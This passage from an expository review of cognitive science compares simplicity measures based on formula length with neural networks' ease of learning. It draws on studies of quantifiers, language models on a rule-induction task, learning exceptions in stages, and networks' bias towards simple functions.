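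They then found the shortest formula for each category in 358 languages with different sets of connectives. Formula length correlated positively with effort in every language, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.77. The correlation was much lower in languages that included exclusive or (XOR) or its negation. A language with XOR gives short formulas to categories that are particularly hard for networks to learn.

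People usually find Type VI the hardest, as both networks and formulas without exclusive or predict. Experiments that support a language without exclusive or will therefore mostly support networks too. If the human language does include exclusive or, the predictions of the rule and network accounts differ more often, which makes the accounts easier to tell apart. Piantadosi and colleagues' results did not settle which kind of language people use.

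Carcassi and Szymanik suggest that networks and formulas may both approximately track the underlying complexity of a category. They tested only one network design, so other designs might produce different correlations.

### Is ease of learning a better measure than length?

In *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that researchers should measure ease of learning directly, because the length of a formula depends on which connectives someone chooses, and using a general-purpose network doesn't require that choice. Their main evidence comes from quantifiers such as "some" and "most".

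Quantifiers in natural languages tend to be *monotone*, meaning that a true sentence stays true when we replace its predicate with a more general one or, for some quantifiers, a more specific one. If most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like going outdoors. "At least 4" and "at most 3" are monotone, but "at least 6 or at most 2" is not. In experiments from 2019, neural networks learned all three but took longer to learn the last. In a 2025 study with many more quantifiers, two quite different kinds of network generally learned the more monotone ones more easily.

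Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik then compared ease of learning and formula length as predictors of how monotone a quantifier is. Ease of learning had a much stronger effect. Adding it to formula length significantly increased the variance explained, but the reverse added very little. Monotone quantifiers have shorter descriptions on average, so the two measures partly agree.

This is good evidence that ease of learning for networks predicts the monotonicity of quantifiers better than formula length does. It doesn't show which rules people find hard, because the analysis predicted monotonicity, not human errors. The paper does cite a 2026 experiment in which adults' learning of new quantifiers followed the same patterns as the networks'.

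Using networks doesn't entirely remove the choice of language either. Carcassi and Szymanik's networks had one input for each feature. If one input had encoded whether an object was "matched", meaning a big triangle or a small circle, type II would have been as easy as type I. The choice of inputs raises the same problem as Goodman's "grue".

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose that sufficiently general learners agree on which meanings are easiest. They accept that this does not hold across all possible meanings, since the no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that some learners will disagree. They therefore limit the claim to "sufficiently natural" sets of meanings, and they call identifying those sets the central problem of their programme.

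### Language models on a human task

Large language models learn to predict the next word of a text and have no built-in logical connectives. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave such models the "wudsy" task that Piantadosi and colleagues had used with people. Descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" replaced the pictures, and the models saw the correct labels for earlier sets before judging the next one. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only Boolean connectives and 78 also needed quantifiers.

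The first experiment tested ten models without extra training. People were right 86% of the time on the Boolean rules and 74% on the other rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 91% and 70%, while Google's small Gemma 7B scored 89% and 76%. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling each set. On the Boolean problems, its labels matched its stated rule 96% of the time. By the end, it had stated a rule equivalent to the correct one for 44% of these problems, compared with 82% for a Bayesian model that prefers short rules. GPT-4's rules tended to be longer. For example, when the rule was "small and blue", it answered in effect "small, blue, and a circle, rectangle or triangle", although every object was one of those shapes. It never stated a correct rule that needed quantifiers.

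Loo and colleagues suggest that people might also lack a strong preference for short rules and instead keep adding conditions to fit new examples. They had no human rules to compare because the participants' descriptions were too vague.

The third experiment measured how closely a model followed people's answers. For each object, the researchers compared the proportion of people who called it wudsy with the probability the model gave to the answer "True". They adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters to match people's answers on one set of sequences, then tested the tuned model on different sequences for the same rules. It explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model did.

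The version of Gemma tuned on people's answers learned to make many of the same mistakes as people, rather than just getting better at the task. However, it failed on some rules that people could learn, including "same colour as another object". Another version, which the researchers tuned on the correct answers, was 93% accurate but explained only 58% of the variance in people's answers.

The fourth experiment left 20 rules out of the tuning, and the model predicted people's answers on them about as well as a version tuned on all 112. But these 20 rules shared connectives and features with the rules used for tuning. For a rule about the majority colour, a concept outside the original set, the model explained none of the variance at first, and only 22% even after tuning on a rule about the minority colour.

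A model without built-in logic can predict people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian model of this task. This weakens the argument that people must have particular logical operations because a model with those operations fits well. The evidence against a preference for short rules is much weaker, because GPT-4 produced the long rules, while the close fit to people came from a tuned version of Gemma, which did not output its rules. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang also tuned a network on answers to this task, and that network moved towards simpler rules.

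Even 2% of Gemma's parameters is more than 100 million adjustable numbers, far more than the Bayesian model has. The tests on new sequences and new rules make it unlikely that Gemma merely memorised answers, but with so many parameters it is hard to tell which of its features made it resemble people.

### Simple rules before exceptions

A much smaller network can show the same early preference for simple rules as people. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used drawings of bugs to teach 207 people a type V concept, a one-feature rule with two exceptions, over 240 training trials. Some people saw the exceptions mixed in throughout, while others saw them gradually become more common or rarer.

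When the exceptions were mixed in throughout, 48% of people were following the one-feature rule by the third of five blocks, and only 25% were following the full rule. In the first block, people were right about the exceptions only 44% of the time, less often than by guessing. This is what would happen if they applied the one-feature rule to bugs that break it.

The researchers also trained one network for each person on exactly the same sequence of bugs. The table shows which strategies people and networks used in the final test:

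| Exceptions during training | People: full rule | Networks: full rule | People: simple rule only | Networks: simple rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradually more common | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| mixed in throughout | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| gradually rarer | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

Rubruck and colleagues attribute the networks' preference to how the networks learn. A network that starts with small connection weights first learns the pattern that accounts for most of the labels, which in this case is the one-feature rule. RULEX and Rational Rules also predict that learners start with a simple rule, but these networks neither search through rules nor assign them probabilities.

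Some of the similarity arises because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's accuracy. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually is more robust, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried.

### Do networks favour compressible functions?

A defender of the simplicity principle can reply that networks succeed because they are also biased towards simple descriptions, even though nobody programmed them to be. Some evidence for this comes from untrained networks. In work by Mingard and colleagues that Carcassi and Szymanik cite, networks with random connection weights were more likely to compute Boolean functions that are true for very few or very many inputs. Among functions true for equally many inputs, they were more likely to compute those with more compressible lists of outputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's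 razor* treats such a bias as a prior and uses Bayes' theorem to study how networks learn Boolean functions.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect networks directly to the two-part code. If a model takes L bits to state and needs an average of D extra bits per example to correct its predictions, its total length over N examples is

L + N × D

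As N grows, the best model can become more complex, just as repeating the labels of the 16 objects favoured the exact formula over "red" with its exceptions.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to judge whether each digit was smaller or larger than 5, but its colour also gave a clue, which was simpler to use and usually less reliable. As the number of training images changed, the networks switched clues in the same order as an ideal compressor. However, Marty and colleagues note that the length of a model depends on the learner, whose built-in knowledge can make some models shorter. A model that is short for a network therefore need not be short when written with "and", "or" and "not".

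Language models can also favour the simpler of two rules that fit. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of binary digits with answers that fitted two rules. One rule copied the first digit (type I of the six Shepard types), and the other took the majority of three later digits (type IV). GPT-4 consistently followed the first.

GPT-4 could have picked up this preference from human writing, but Deora and colleagues found a similar one in small models that were never trained on human writing. They trained the models on some sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous symbol and others in which it depended on the previous three. Given a sequence of the first kind, the models used only the previous symbol, although a three-symbol pattern could fit the sequence equally well. Deora and colleagues explain this by Bayesian averaging,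 which doesn't need a prior favouring short descriptions.

The reply is sound but limited. If networks favour compressible functions, their success is consistent with the claims that simple concepts are easier and that people prefer them. But the networks produce similar results without storing short formulas, which weakens the case for using either result as evidence that people store them.

Networks do not always prefer simplicity. Piasini and colleagues trained networks to find the closer shape, and these networks had almost no preference for simplicity, unlike people making the same judgement. People's preference therefore needs an explanation beyond a general tendency of networks.
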